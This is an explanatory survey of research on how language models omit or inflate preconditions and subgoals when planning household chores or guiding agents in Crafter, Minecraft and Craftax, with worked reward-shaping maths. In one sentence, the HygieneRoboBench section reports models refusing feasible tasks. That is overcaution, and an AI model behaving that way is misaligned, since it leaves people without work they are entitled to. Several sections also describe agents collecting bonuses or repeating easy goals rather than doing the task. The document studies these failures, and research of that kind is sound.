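*TaskGround* tests GPT-5 on FullHome, a benchmark of 400 household chores. The model receives a description of a whole simulated home and a request in everyday language. In one example, a grandmother says that rain is coming into her office and asks for her cup and the small table to be ready there. The robot should close the window and clean the table and cup before putting the cup on the table, although she mentions none of these steps. Some tasks check only the final state, while others, called process tasks, also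 check intermediate conditions and their order.

On the VirtualHome tasks, GPT-5 met 77.9% of the hidden conditions when only the final state counted, but only 49.8% on process tasks. A shorter description of the home raised the share of relevant objects GPT-5 identified from 78% to 90%, but it still met only 49.3% of the conditions on process tasks, so overlooking relevant objects was not the main cause of the lower score.

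The figure rose to 67.2% when GPT-5 listed the goals before acting and a set of fixed rules completed its list. For example, a model may list "the cup is in the dishwasher" and "the dishwasher is on" but leave out that the dishwasher must be closed, and a rule then adds the missing goal. Listing goals also helped without the rules, with large gains for GPT-4o and some other models, and adding the rules helped further. Although the team fixed the rules in advance, they cover much the same household routines as the benchmark's hidden conditions, such as closing an appliance before starting it, so they would probably help less with chores nobody had thought of.

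More recent models still struggle with non-blocking steps, even when they are given the rules. In *HygieneRoboBench*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a model a record of what a two-armed robot has touched and ask it to finish a chore. If a gripper has touched something contaminated, the robot must wash or replace the gripper's contact pad before handling food. Nothing physically stops the robot from skipping this step. It also can't wash after every action, because time and supplies are limited.

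DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash finished the task safely or correctly reported that it was impossible in 90.7% of 624 cases, compared with 89.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 78.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 46.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna. In one failure, DeepSeek's model put the leftovers away as requested, but it picked up a food container without first cleaning off peanut residue that its gripper had picked up from a shared handle. Other failures included timing errors and refusals of feasible tasks.

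Every model received the hygiene rules and the preconditions of every action, so the benchmark measures whether a model applies requirements it is given. A model that had to recall them might do worse. Chen and colleagues also built a planner in which GPT-5.6-Sol only interprets the request, while ordinary software tracks contamination and a constraint solver writes the plan. This planner succeeded in 94.4% of cases and never submitted an invalid plan. If a requirement is on a judge's list and software can check it, it looks safer to have software check it than the judge.

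### Scoring the lists themselves

Failed plans reveal omissions only indirectly. A more direct method is to have a model write out the preconditions of an action and compare its list with a correct one. The usual measures are

precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|  and  recall = |P ∩ T| / |T|

where P is what the model predicted, T is what is true, P ∩ T is their overlap, and the bars count members. Suppose that taking a bottle from the fridge has three preconditions: the robot is at the fridge, the door is open, and a hand is free. A model lists the first and the last. Everything on its list is correct, so precision is 2/2, or 1, but recall is only 2/3. High precision with lower recall is therefore the pattern to expect from omission, whether the list contains preconditions, Minecraft recipes or a judge's criteria.

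That holds only when P and T contain the items on the lists. *Code Models Are Zero-Shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) instead uses P for the situations in which the model's list permits the action, and T for those in which the action is actually possible. If the robot is at the fridge with a free hand in ten recorded situations, and the door is open in four of them, a list that omits the requirement that the door be open permits the action in all ten.

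| Effect of leaving out "the door is open" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counting items on the list | 1 | 0.67 |
| Counting situations | 0.4 | 1 |

When precision and recall are measured over the situations in which a list of preconditions allows an action, omitting a precondition lowers precision and adding an unnecessary one lowers recall. High precision with lower recall therefore suggests that the lists are too strict.

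Logeswaran and colleagues found that pattern when they showed models trained on computer code some successful attempts, written as programs, and asked for each action's preconditions. They discarded any condition that a successful attempt had violated and preferred the strictest of the rest. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, recall was 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.92 and 0.90, so precision must have been close to 1. In a test on restaurant bookings, the model added an unnecessary condition. It let the system answer a user's question only after a successful database search, because every example had included one. Recall for that action was 0.57.

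The models' lists of preconditions also leave some out. In ALFWorld, an agent can clean an object only at a sink, but the model's list required only that the agent hold the object. The lists for heating and cooling likewise omitted the microwave and the fridge. Precision stayed high anyway, perhaps because few of the recorded situations depended on these conditions. The filtering step can't fix these omissions because it can only remove false conditions.

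When the team used the lists to reject an agent's impossible actions, the share of actions whose true preconditions held rose from 81% to 96%. The share of tasks completed rose only from 44% to 48%, which fits the earlier finding that SayCan could miss the goal even when it chose only possible actions.

Li and colleagues compare the preconditions and effects that a model writes, item by item, with those written by experts. GPT-4o's F1 score was 46.7% on VirtualHome and 60.9% on BEHAVIOR, and o1-preview's was 48.0% and 69.5%. The models tended to leave object states, such as whether a cabinet is open, out of preconditions and to add too many spatial relations.

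A planning program can often find a plan even when its list of preconditions is inaccurate. When Li and colleagues ran one on the lists for VirtualHome, it found a plan most often (91.9% of the time) with those from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose F1 score was only 34.1%. Missing preconditions may be part of the reason, because a plan is easier to find if it doesn't require the door to be open. Li and colleagues warn that such plans may not work in the actual environment. Similarly, an agent would score higher on a checklist with missing items because it would have fewer to satisfy.

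Asking a model to check a finished list doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Text2World* (2025) had a language model check formal descriptions of actions for errors, including missing preconditions such as holding the key before unlocking a door. Its accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing, and its recall was 45%. The experiment covered several kinds of error and dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would find omissions alone.

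Human approval of a list of preconditions doesn't guarantee that the list is correct. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, had GPT-4 write cooking plans with the preconditions and effects of each step. They had noticed that GPT-4 could state preconditions but didn't always apply them when it wrote a plan. Five people then judged whether the preconditions and effects of each of 30 sampled actions were reasonable, and the majority decided.

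Such a vote measures plausibility, so a rater can approve "the oven is hot" as a precondition for baking bread without noticing that the list doesn't mention opening the oven door. The method may also remove some mundane steps, because Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 discard steps with weak links to the rest of the plan. Turning the oven off afterwards would be an obvious candidate for removal, because no later step depends on it.

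### Preferences that nobody states

Some requirements are preferences that differ from person to person, so no general list can include them. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built Preference-based Planning, a benchmark of 290 such preferences. The model receives three records of someone's behaviour, then a new room and a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple", and must infer which of that person's habits applies. Some preferences are categorical, such as whether eggs go in the fridge or the pantry, and others concern the order of tasks.

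The error measure is the number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the reference plan. Reference plans average 15.8 actions for categorical preferences and 35.9 for preferences about order.

| Model and type of preference | Plans directly from the records | States the preference, then plans | Receives the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, categorical | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
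| GPT-5.5, order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, categorical | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

GPT-5.5 received its records as text, while Gemini received video. Both models planned the categorical tasks almost perfectly when given the correct preference, but their errors rose sharply when they had to infer it. Stating the inferred preference before planning cut the error by roughly half or more. Simply prompting the model to consider the person's preferences and then output a plan gave much of the same benefit. For tasks about order, more than a quarter of the plan still needed changing even with the correct preference.

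Xu and colleagues also withheld the records to see how much a model could guess. GPT-5.5 identified 82.0% of the categorical preferences without the records and 92.5% with them. For preferences about order, its accuracy fell from 78.0% with the records to 18.7% without them. Opening a fridge before taking something out also involves order, but the order is the same in every home, so a model could have learned it from text. Steps like this are therefore probably easier for models to list than the results on personal preferences suggest.

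Washing fruit before cutting it is a non-blocking step, because the fruit can be cut unwashed. When shown someone washing fruit and then cutting it, Gemini often planned to cut the fruit without washing it. It was far more likely to include washing when it first wrote that the person goes to the sink before using the knife.

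## ELLM: rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests

In the household tests, a missing step spoils one plan, but when a language model's suggestions determine what earns reward, the same omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a skill. This happened in ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"), which Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. ELLM's language model never scores behaviour, so the results are evidence about systems that propose goals, not about reward judges.

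### Crafter

Du and colleagues tested ELLM mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each attempt takes place in a new random world of grassland, forest, lakes and caves. The agent sees only a small area around itself. It has to eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks, and it can gather materials and make tools.

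Hafner measures progress by 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, which the agent makes at a table. The game gives one point the first time the agent unlocks each achievement in an attempt, and adds or subtracts a little when the agent's health changes. Human experts average 14.3 points.

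Du and colleagues withheld this reward during a first phase of training to find out whether a language model could supply a substitute. They also made choosing an action harder. In the original game, a single "do" action means "attack" in front of a zombie and "drink" in front of water. They replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, which gave the agent 260 possible actions, including nonsense such as "drink furnace".

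### How ELLM rewards the agent

At every step, ELLM does the following:

1. A program describes the state in words: what the agent can see, what it carries, and whether it is, for example, hungry.
2. Codex, an OpenAI language model, receives this description with a list of permitted verbs and two worked examples. It answers the question "What do you do?" with a few goals, such as "chop tree".
3. ELLM drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in this attempt.
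4. The agent acts, and another program writes a caption for the action, such as "eat cow".
5. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns the caption and each remaining goal into vectors, and ELLM rewards the agent if the caption is close enough to one of the goals.

Write c for the caption, g for a goal and E for the vector that SentenceBERT produces. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

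sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The reward is the highest similarity between the caption and any remaining goal if that exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goals are "cut down tree" and "drink water", T is 0.9, and the agent chops a tree. Real vectors have hundreds of components, but this invented example uses two. Let E be (3, 4) for the caption "chop tree", (4, 3) for "cut down tree" and (4, −3) for "drink water". Each vector has length 5. The similarity to "cut down tree" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the similarity to "drink water" is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The agent earns 0.96, which is above T. If it chops another tree, it earns nothing, because ELLM has dropped that goal. Du and colleagues found that without this rule, the agent just repeated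 a few easy goals.

### False suggestions

Du and colleagues sorted both the suggestions and the goals that earned reward into four groups.

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

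A bad suggestion has no effect on the reward until the agent carries it out. The agent can't place lava, or drink water where there is none, so impossible and out-of-context goals almost never earn reward. Nonsensical goals often earn it, because ELLM counts a goal as achieved when the agent tries the action in front of the right object. For example, an agent facing a plant can earn reward by attacking it. Removing the other two kinds of bad goal would raise the nonsensical share only to about 20% (16.4 out of 81.3). The rest of the rise may come from how easy these goals are, since the agent meets grass far more often than skeletons.

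The 1.1% also includes cases where the agent earned reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe. The association judge in the fridge example made a similar mistake when it rewarded the robot for reaching for juice behind a closed door.

Despite these errors, agents trained on ELLM's rewards unlocked about 6 achievements per attempt. Three methods that reward only novelty averaged fewer than 3. One of them rewarded each verb-noun pair that the agent tried in front of a matching object, once per attempt, so it differed from ELLM mainly in having no language model to choose the goals. Agents trained with an oracle that suggested every sensible goal available at each moment, and rewarded it exactly, unlocked about 9.

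False suggestions seem to harm exploration only to a limited extent. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with more instructions but only one example scene. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and more than half of the rewarded goals went against common sense, but the agents explored about as well as before.

### The missing wood pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues warn that a gap like this can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph of Crafter's prerequisites that shows the consequences of this gap.

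| Achievement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Collect stone, collect coal | Wood pickaxe |
| Place stone, place furnace | Stone |
| Make stone pickaxe, make stone sword | Stone, wood, table |
| Collect iron | Stone pickaxe |
| Make iron pickaxe, make iron sword | Iron, coal, wood, furnace |
| Collect diamond | Iron pickaxe |

All ten achievements in the left-hand column depend on the wood pickaxe, directly or indirectly, so an agent that never makes one can unlock at most 11 of the 22. Even the oracle averages only 9, which an agent could match without ever making a pickaxe. The gap between the average scores of 6 and 9 therefore doesn't measure how many achievements an agent loses by not making one.

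The agent can expose many false suggestions by trying them and finding that nothing happens, but it can't detect a missing suggestion this way. If the language model leaves out "make wood pickaxe", the agent may still make one by chance while exploring, but it earns no reward for doing so, and training doesn't make the action more likely. Because the agent needs a pickaxe to collect stone, a reward for collecting stone could in principle teach it to make one first. ELLM weakened that incentive by sometimes rewarding the agent for trying to mine stone with bare hands.

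Results from Housekeep, a simulator in which the agent tidies misplaced objects, give some evidence that missed goals hurt the agent more than false ones. The language model answered yes or no for every pairing of an object with a place. It rejected 88–94% of the wrong places across all four tasks. It accepted 86–88% of the right places in two tasks, but only 50% and 67% in the others. Agents did much better in the two tasks where it accepted more of the right places, although the rooms and objects also differed.

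Minecraft guides routinely describe a wooden pickaxe as one of the first tools to make, so reporting bias may not explain the missing pickaxe. Du and colleagues attribute such errors to missing knowledge of the domain. The prompt is another plausible cause. It described the setting only as "a game", and none of the seven goals in its worked examples used the verb "make". Those seven account for almost half of the 15 different good goals that Codex suggested. Codex did propose making a table, however, so the examples can't be the whole explanation. Codex was also suggesting what to do next without a final goal, such as a diamond, to work back from. That is harder than a judge's task of listing the prerequisites of a named goal.

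The harm lasts only as long as nothing else rewards the missing step. Du and colleagues later gave agents the task of mining stone, using the earlier training to guide exploration. Every method failed when only the stone earned reward, so the team added rewards for the intermediate steps, including the pickaxe. With these rewards, ELLM was the only method to score above zero on all seven follow-up tasks.

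Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, telling the language model what the agent has achieved so far, or putting knowledge of the game into the prompt. Fan and colleagues did the last of these by giving the language model DeepSeek-V3 the Crafter paper and part of the game's code. It produced the graph above, which matched the game's rules. A smaller model then used the graph to plan three subgoals at a time for an agent that also received the game's own reward. The agent's overall Crafter score, which combines the success rates of all 22 achievements, was 17.6% with the game knowledge and 13.1% without it. A complete list helps, but this one came from documentation that household tasks don't have.

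### Adding a judge's scores without changing the best policy

Fan and colleagues gave the agent a bonus the first time it reached each subgoal in a plan. When they gave the bonus every time, the score fell to 15.5%, slightly below the 16.1% with no bonus. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but an agent can learn to collect bonuses instead of doing the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this side effect. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the task reward plus

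F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls, so it can't profit by going round in circles.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply this to a reward judge in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They prompt a language model to rate how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and multiply the rating by a constant to get the potential.

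To see why a bad score does no lasting harm, add up F over an attempt of three steps, writing Φ₀ for the potential of the first state, Φ₁ for that of the second, and so on:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel in this telescoping sum. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ₀ remains, whatever the agent did. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's total can't change which policy is best.

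Suppose an agent has wood, stands at a crafting table and earns a reward of 1 for collecting stone. The judge ignores the need for a pickaxe, so it assigns a potential of 0.5 to the starting state and only 0.1 to holding a pickaxe. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the attempt ends with potential 0 once the agent has the stone. The table compares two policies under three rewards.

| Policy | Task reward only | Task reward plus the judge's raw score | Task reward plus shaping |
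|---|---|---|---|
| Make the pickaxe, then mine stone | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Stay at the table for ever | 0 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

When the raw score is used as a bonus, the agent earns the most reward by standing still. Shaping lowers both totals by 0.5, so the gap between them stays the same.

The poor potential still slows learning, because making the pickaxe earns −0.41 at once (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5), whereas staying put for a step earns −0.05. Until the agent has found the stone, the rewards it has received discourage making the pickaxe. Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning", but by any amount, so an agent with a limited training budget may never make the pickaxe.

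The guarantee also has a drawback, because shaping prevents good advice as well as bad from changing which policy is best. If the task reward ignores whether the fridge is closed afterwards, a judge that scores a closed fridge higher can't make closing it part of the best policy. Shaping can help an agent find blocking steps sooner, but non-blocking steps have to be in the task reward. Many reward judges are used because no other reward is available. With no task reward, as in ELLM's first phase, shaping gives every policy the same total and the agent has nothing to learn.

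### When the subgoal changes

For the cancellation to work in a task without end, the potentials must stay within fixed limits and γ must be below 1, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the final potential must be 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Otherwise the leftover γ³Φ₃ rewards some endings more than others. For example, if an attempt ends when the agent dies and the judge scores that last state highly, the agent receives some reward for dying. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the standard fix of setting the potential to 0 at the last step.

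Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state task with four sets of potentials, some of them 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. The best policy was the same each time. But they didn't set the final potential to 0, which left an extra term in the policy's value. When every state had potential 1, this term was 0.9², so the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.71 instead of −0.10. The extra term didn't change which policy was best here, but it could in a task with several endings.

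The potential itself may change during training. Researchers had argued that it must settle before the agent can, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved otherwise in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The sum still telescopes if F uses each state's potential at the time the agent was there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival. A judge may therefore revise its scores as training goes on, provided that the new score of a state serves both as the end of one step and as the start of the next.

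The formula in Hounwanou and colleagues breaks this rule whenever the subgoal changes. It scores both ends of a step against the same subgoal g:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

If the agent then moves on to subgoal g′, the next step starts from Φ(s′, g′), which doesn't cancel Φ(s′, g). Each change leaves behind

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

Suppose the agent has finished making a pickaxe, for a score of 1, and the judge gives 0.2 for progress towards the next subgoal. With γ at 0.9, the leftover reward is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, which is in effect an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal. A policy can then gain by completing more subgoals, even unnecessary ones, so the proof holds only while the subgoal stays the same.

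If the shaping reward uses the new subgoal for the new state, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), the potentials cancel again. The agent then receives a penalty when it completes a subgoal, because its progress on the new one starts near zero. A potential that also counts completed subgoals avoids this penalty, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from subgoals.

Even correct formulas can fail in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines how well the guarantee holds in modern training systems, which may reuse stored experience or rescale rewards.

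Nobody has yet shown that the framework speeds up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off when they trained agents, because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. To test the subgoals, they had the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had written, though the true coverage may be higher because the team matched subgoals by shared words. Differences in wording also spoiled training. The program that checked for completed subgoals searched for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the plans used others, such as "Move down to reach the wall". In three runs, the agent never advanced past its first subgoal.

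### Trying out several lists

In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) use a language model to propose several ways to divide a task into subgoals. They train a separate agent on each version and select the version whose agent earns the highest average return.

On DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent needs a key to get through a locked door, the best-performing list had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door, and reach the goal. It outperformed both the single instruction "go to goal" and a list of five subgoals that also included walking to the key and walking to the door. The two extra subgoals were true prerequisites, but they added little because an agent can't pick up a key or open a door without reaching it first.

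Once the list of subgoals is fixed, the language model writes several candidate reward functions for them and selects one after tests in the environment. An image model, CLIP, identifies the current subgoal from the screen, and another network divides the credit among the steps of the attempt. CLIP learned from labels that a program derived from facts such as whether the agent was carrying the key. In one case, after the agent had opened the door and dropped the key, the program's label was still to get the key, but CLIP correctly identified the subgoal as going to the goal.

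On DoorKey, this system learned faster than a version without subgoals, which scored each step against the whole task, and much faster than training on the task reward alone. Training on the task reward alone eventually caught up, and in some cases finished about 5% ahead. On a harder task with two locked doors, only the system with subgoals and training on the task reward alone worked in all three runs, and the system with subgoals did best. The version without subgoals crashed because of numerical errors in two of its three runs, so comparing it with the full system on this task gives little evidence about the value of subgoals.

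Selecting lists by return favours those that help an agent finish the task, so it can reveal that one list lacks a blocking step if another list includes it. It would not favour a list for including a non-blocking step that the return ignores. It also cannot help if every proposed list omits the same step, as Codex omitted the wood pickaxe. Adding the missing step requires another method, such as SCALAR's use of an agent's experience to repair missing prerequisites.

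## DECKARD and SCALAR: correcting prerequisite lists with an agent's experience

An agent's attempts may reveal a step that a language model omits from every list it proposes. If the agent succeeds despite an incomplete list, it must have met the missing requirement, so the record of that success includes the missing step. DECKARD (2023) was the first system to apply this idea to a language model's guesses about prerequisites, and SCALAR (March 2026) develops it much further. In both systems the language model writes lists and never scores behaviour, so the results are evidence about how to improve a checklist, not about how well a judge applies one.

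### DECKARD: recipes as guesses

In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) built DECKARD to craft items in Minecraft. For each of 391 items, they asked Codex to write an entry listing the item's ingredients, the tool needed to mine it, and whether making it takes a crafting table or a furnace. A program turned the entries into a graph with an arrow from each requirement to the item that needs it. The table compares Codex's entries with the game's rules, first for all items and then for the 37 in the chain of tools from wood to diamond.

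| Codex's entry | All items | Tool chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right about whether the item is collected or crafted | 57% | 100% |
| Right about the crafting table and furnace | 84% | 96% |
| Right ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Right ingredients and quantities | 55% | 69% |
| Leaves out a requirement | 35% | 26% |
| Adds a false requirement | 42% | 8% |

Codex's knowledge was strongest on the tool chain, where it seldom listed false requirements but still omitted at least one real requirement from about a quarter of the entries. Better knowledge of a subject evidently reduced false requirements much more than omissions.

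DECKARD alternates between two phases. In the "Dream" phase, it picks an item the agent hasn't made yet but, according to the graph, should be able to reach from items it already has. If the user has named a goal, DECKARD considers only items on the predicted path to it. In the "Wake" phase, the agent gathers the predicted ingredients and explores until it gets the item or runs out of time. The first time the agent succeeds, DECKARD replaces the predicted requirements with the ones it observed. For example, Codex had predicted that an agent could pick up glass without crafting it or using a tool. When the agent eventually made glass, DECKARD added the correct recipe to the graph.

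Because the predictions reduced how much it had to explore, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million when it had to build the graph from scratch.

To find out how much the errors matter, Nottingham and colleagues added arrows to a correct graph and deleted others. Each added arrow wrongly made sand an ingredient of some item, while each deletion removed a required ingredient, tool or crafting table. Even with many errors of either kind, the agent learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than it did without predictions, but a stone pickaxe is only a few steps into the game. DECKARD can't work out what a recipe lacks. After a set number of failed attempts at every promising item, it widens its search and relies on the agent happening to carry the right thing, which becomes less likely as recipes get longer.

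*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in DECKARD, which never revises a recipe that keeps failing. The paper's system, XENON, first tries each of the game's three ways of getting an item (mining, crafting and smelting). If all three fail repeatedly, it treats the recipe as wrong and revises it using the ingredients of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained. After several unsuccessful revisions, it has the agent collect eight of every known resource and try again.

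They compared the systems on 67 items, using a 7-billion-parameter model whose initial lists omitted a requirement for 57% of items. An adapted version of DECKARD finished with about 40% of its recipes correct. XENON reached about 60% in one version of Minecraft and 90% in another where the agent had more capable control software. Asking the language model to correct its own recipes after failures did no better than DECKARD. In one case, the model guessed that an iron nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table, when it actually requires an iron ingot. The model gave the same answer again after a prompt that included the failure and the agent's inventory, which contained two iron ingots.

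### How SCALAR learns a skill

Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, use a language model to define whole skills, which reinforcement learning then teaches to the agent. They use GPT-5, and the process has six steps:

1. GPT-5 reads a tutorial for the game and proposes skills, such as collecting wood, together with what each one achieves.
2. For each skill, it writes down the preconditions and the resources that the skill uses up. The preconditions and effects together form an operator, a standard format in automated planning.
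3. SCALAR discards any skill that isn't feasible, meaning that no combination of accepted skills can make its preconditions true. It also discards any skill that isn't novel because existing skills already achieve the same effects.
4. GPT-5 writes code that checks whether the skill has succeeded and code that calculates its reward.
5. A planning program finds a sequence of trained skills that makes the new skill's preconditions true. The agent carries out that sequence and then practises the new skill.
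6. After the first successes, GPT-5 compares the trajectories with the operator and corrects it. If the operator changes, SCALAR throws away the partly trained policy and starts again.

The reward code is short. For making a stone pickaxe, the agent earns 1 when it gets the pickaxe and, until then, 0.01 for each square it moves closer to the crafting table. GPT-5 is used only between training runs and never scores an attempt, so language-model fees for all the reported experiments totaled $2.83.

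Training also teaches the agent things that aren't in any operator. When the agent carries out several skills in a row, the earlier skills receive credit for rewards that the later ones earn. For example, the operator for collecting iron requires only that the agent end up with iron. An agent could meet this requirement while low on health and next to a monster, but it would probably fail at the next skill, so the policy learns to avoid ending that way.

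Carrying out the earlier skills takes time, and on long tasks the agent may get little practice at the new one. SCALAR therefore saves the state of the game when the new skill's preconditions are first met, and usually restarts from there. Zabounidis and colleagues call this frontier checkpointing.

### Why start and end states mislead

The operator for making an iron pickaxe looks like this:

| Part of the operator | Content |
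|---|---|
| Must hold beforehand | Crafting table placed, furnace placed, stone pickaxe in hand, at least 2 wood, 1 iron and 1 coal |
| Used up | 1 wood, 1 iron, 1 coal |
| Gained | Iron pickaxe |

To explain why GPT-5 needs the whole trajectory, Zabounidis and colleagues imagine a game in which making a pickaxe takes 3 iron but the operator lists only 2. The planner delivers 2 iron, and the agent usually fails. Occasionally the agent mines some iron ore nearby and makes the pickaxe.

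Suppose GPT-5 saw only the beginning and end of such an attempt. The agent started with 2 iron and finished with a pickaxe and no iron, so 2 iron would seem to be enough. The correct sum is

iron used = iron at the start + iron collected on the way − iron at the end

which gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. The middle term appears only in the full trajectory. Without it, every success seems to confirm the mistaken operator, because the attempts that succeed are exactly those in which the agent made up the shortage.

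Anyone who revises a judge's checklist from final outcomes could make the same error. If a robot finds a fridge closed, opens it and brings the juice, a record of the first and last states doesn't show that opening the door was necessary.

### Results in Craftax

The experiments used Craftax, a fast benchmark inspired by Crafter, the survival game from the ELLM experiments. Craftax-Classic has one surface map, and its two hardest long tasks are eating a plant and collecting a diamond. The full version adds eight underground levels and makes resources scarcer. An agent must kill eight orcs in the dungeon before it can enter the Gnomish Mines below.

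Each figure is the percentage of attempts that succeeded after a billion frames of training, averaged over five runs. The first row gives the best result on each task among six standard reinforcement-learning methods, so its figures come from different methods.

| System | Eat plant | Collect diamond | Enter dungeon | Unlock ladder to mines | Enter mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method | 55.3 | 46.9 | 96.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
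| SCALAR | 91.7 | 88.2 | 58.4 | 35.0 | 9.1 |
| SCALAR without checkpointing | 90.7 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| SCALAR without checkpointing or trajectory analysis | 0.0 | 67.3 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The last two rows differ only in trajectory analysis, so they show its effect. For the Gnomish Mines, removing it lowers success from 1.3% to 0%. Removing checkpointing accounts for the much larger fall from 9.1% to 1.3%. Zabounidis and colleagues credit trajectory analysis with the entire difference between 9% and 0%, but their table doesn't support this. Trajectory analysis did make a large difference on the other four tasks.

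The diamond result mainly concerns prerequisite lists that overstated the materials needed. GPT-5 proposed 12 skills for this task, and 8 passed the filters. Its operators required the agent to gather 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, when 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. Trajectory analysis corrected all three amounts. The agent then spent less time gathering materials and more time practising the search for diamonds, and its success rate rose from 67.3% to 88.2%.

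Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the inflated amounts to GPT-5 drawing on games like Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe requires 3 iron. Their prompt probably also contributed, since it included instructions to list recommended requirements as well as necessary ones and to estimate consumption "leaning slightly higher for a safe margin." A judge's checklist written under similar instructions might include items that a good attempt doesn't need.

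SCALAR did worse than every standard method at entering the dungeon. The standard methods rewarded every achievement in the game, including defeating zombies and skeletons, so their agents practised fighting. SCALAR trained only what its operators required. An agent can reach the dungeon without fighting on the surface, so trajectory analysis never added combat to the prerequisite list, and the agent lacked a skill that helps it survive underground. A version of SCALAR with a transformer network, which has a memory of earlier observations, reached 85.2%, below most of the standard methods.

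### Staying alive while a plant grows

Eat Plant is the Craftax task that most resembles the problem of mundane steps. A plant takes about 600 timesteps to ripen, and the agent has to sleep, eat and drink in the meantime. Zabounidis and colleagues report that GPT-5 left these behaviours out because the game manual doesn't mention that the task requires them, and that they were found by analysing the trajectories of successful attempts. The success rate was 90.7% with trajectory analysis and zero without it.

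This is the most striking evidence so far that experience can make up for an ordinary step missing from a list. But it's unclear whether sleeping, eating and drinking were ever added to the list. The paper doesn't include the corrected operator for Eat Plant, and its prompts suggest another explanation.

The first prompt instructs GPT-5 to include skills for eating, drinking and sleeping, so GPT-5 only had to connect these activities with waiting for a plant. When a skill keeps failing, another prompt forbids GPT-5 from adding eating, drinking or sleeping as prerequisites. The planner would do each of these only once, before the skill began, but an agent that waits 600 steps has to eat and drink repeatedly. The prompt recommends adding useful items instead, such as a wooden sword, to help the agent survive while it learns to look after itself.

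The reward code also penalizes losing health, whichever skill the agent is learning. Hunger reduces health, so this penalty gives the agent a reason to eat even if the operator doesn't include food. The corrected operator may only have ensured that the agent set out better equipped, with the agent learning to eat and drink through reinforcement learning. The prompt for analysing successful attempts doesn't contain the ban, so GPT-5 could also have added the survival steps directly.

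Either explanation is good for training an agent. But a reward judge can use a correction only if it appears on the checklist. If a sword was added to the operator and the policy learned to eat, a judge using that operator would still give no credit for eating.

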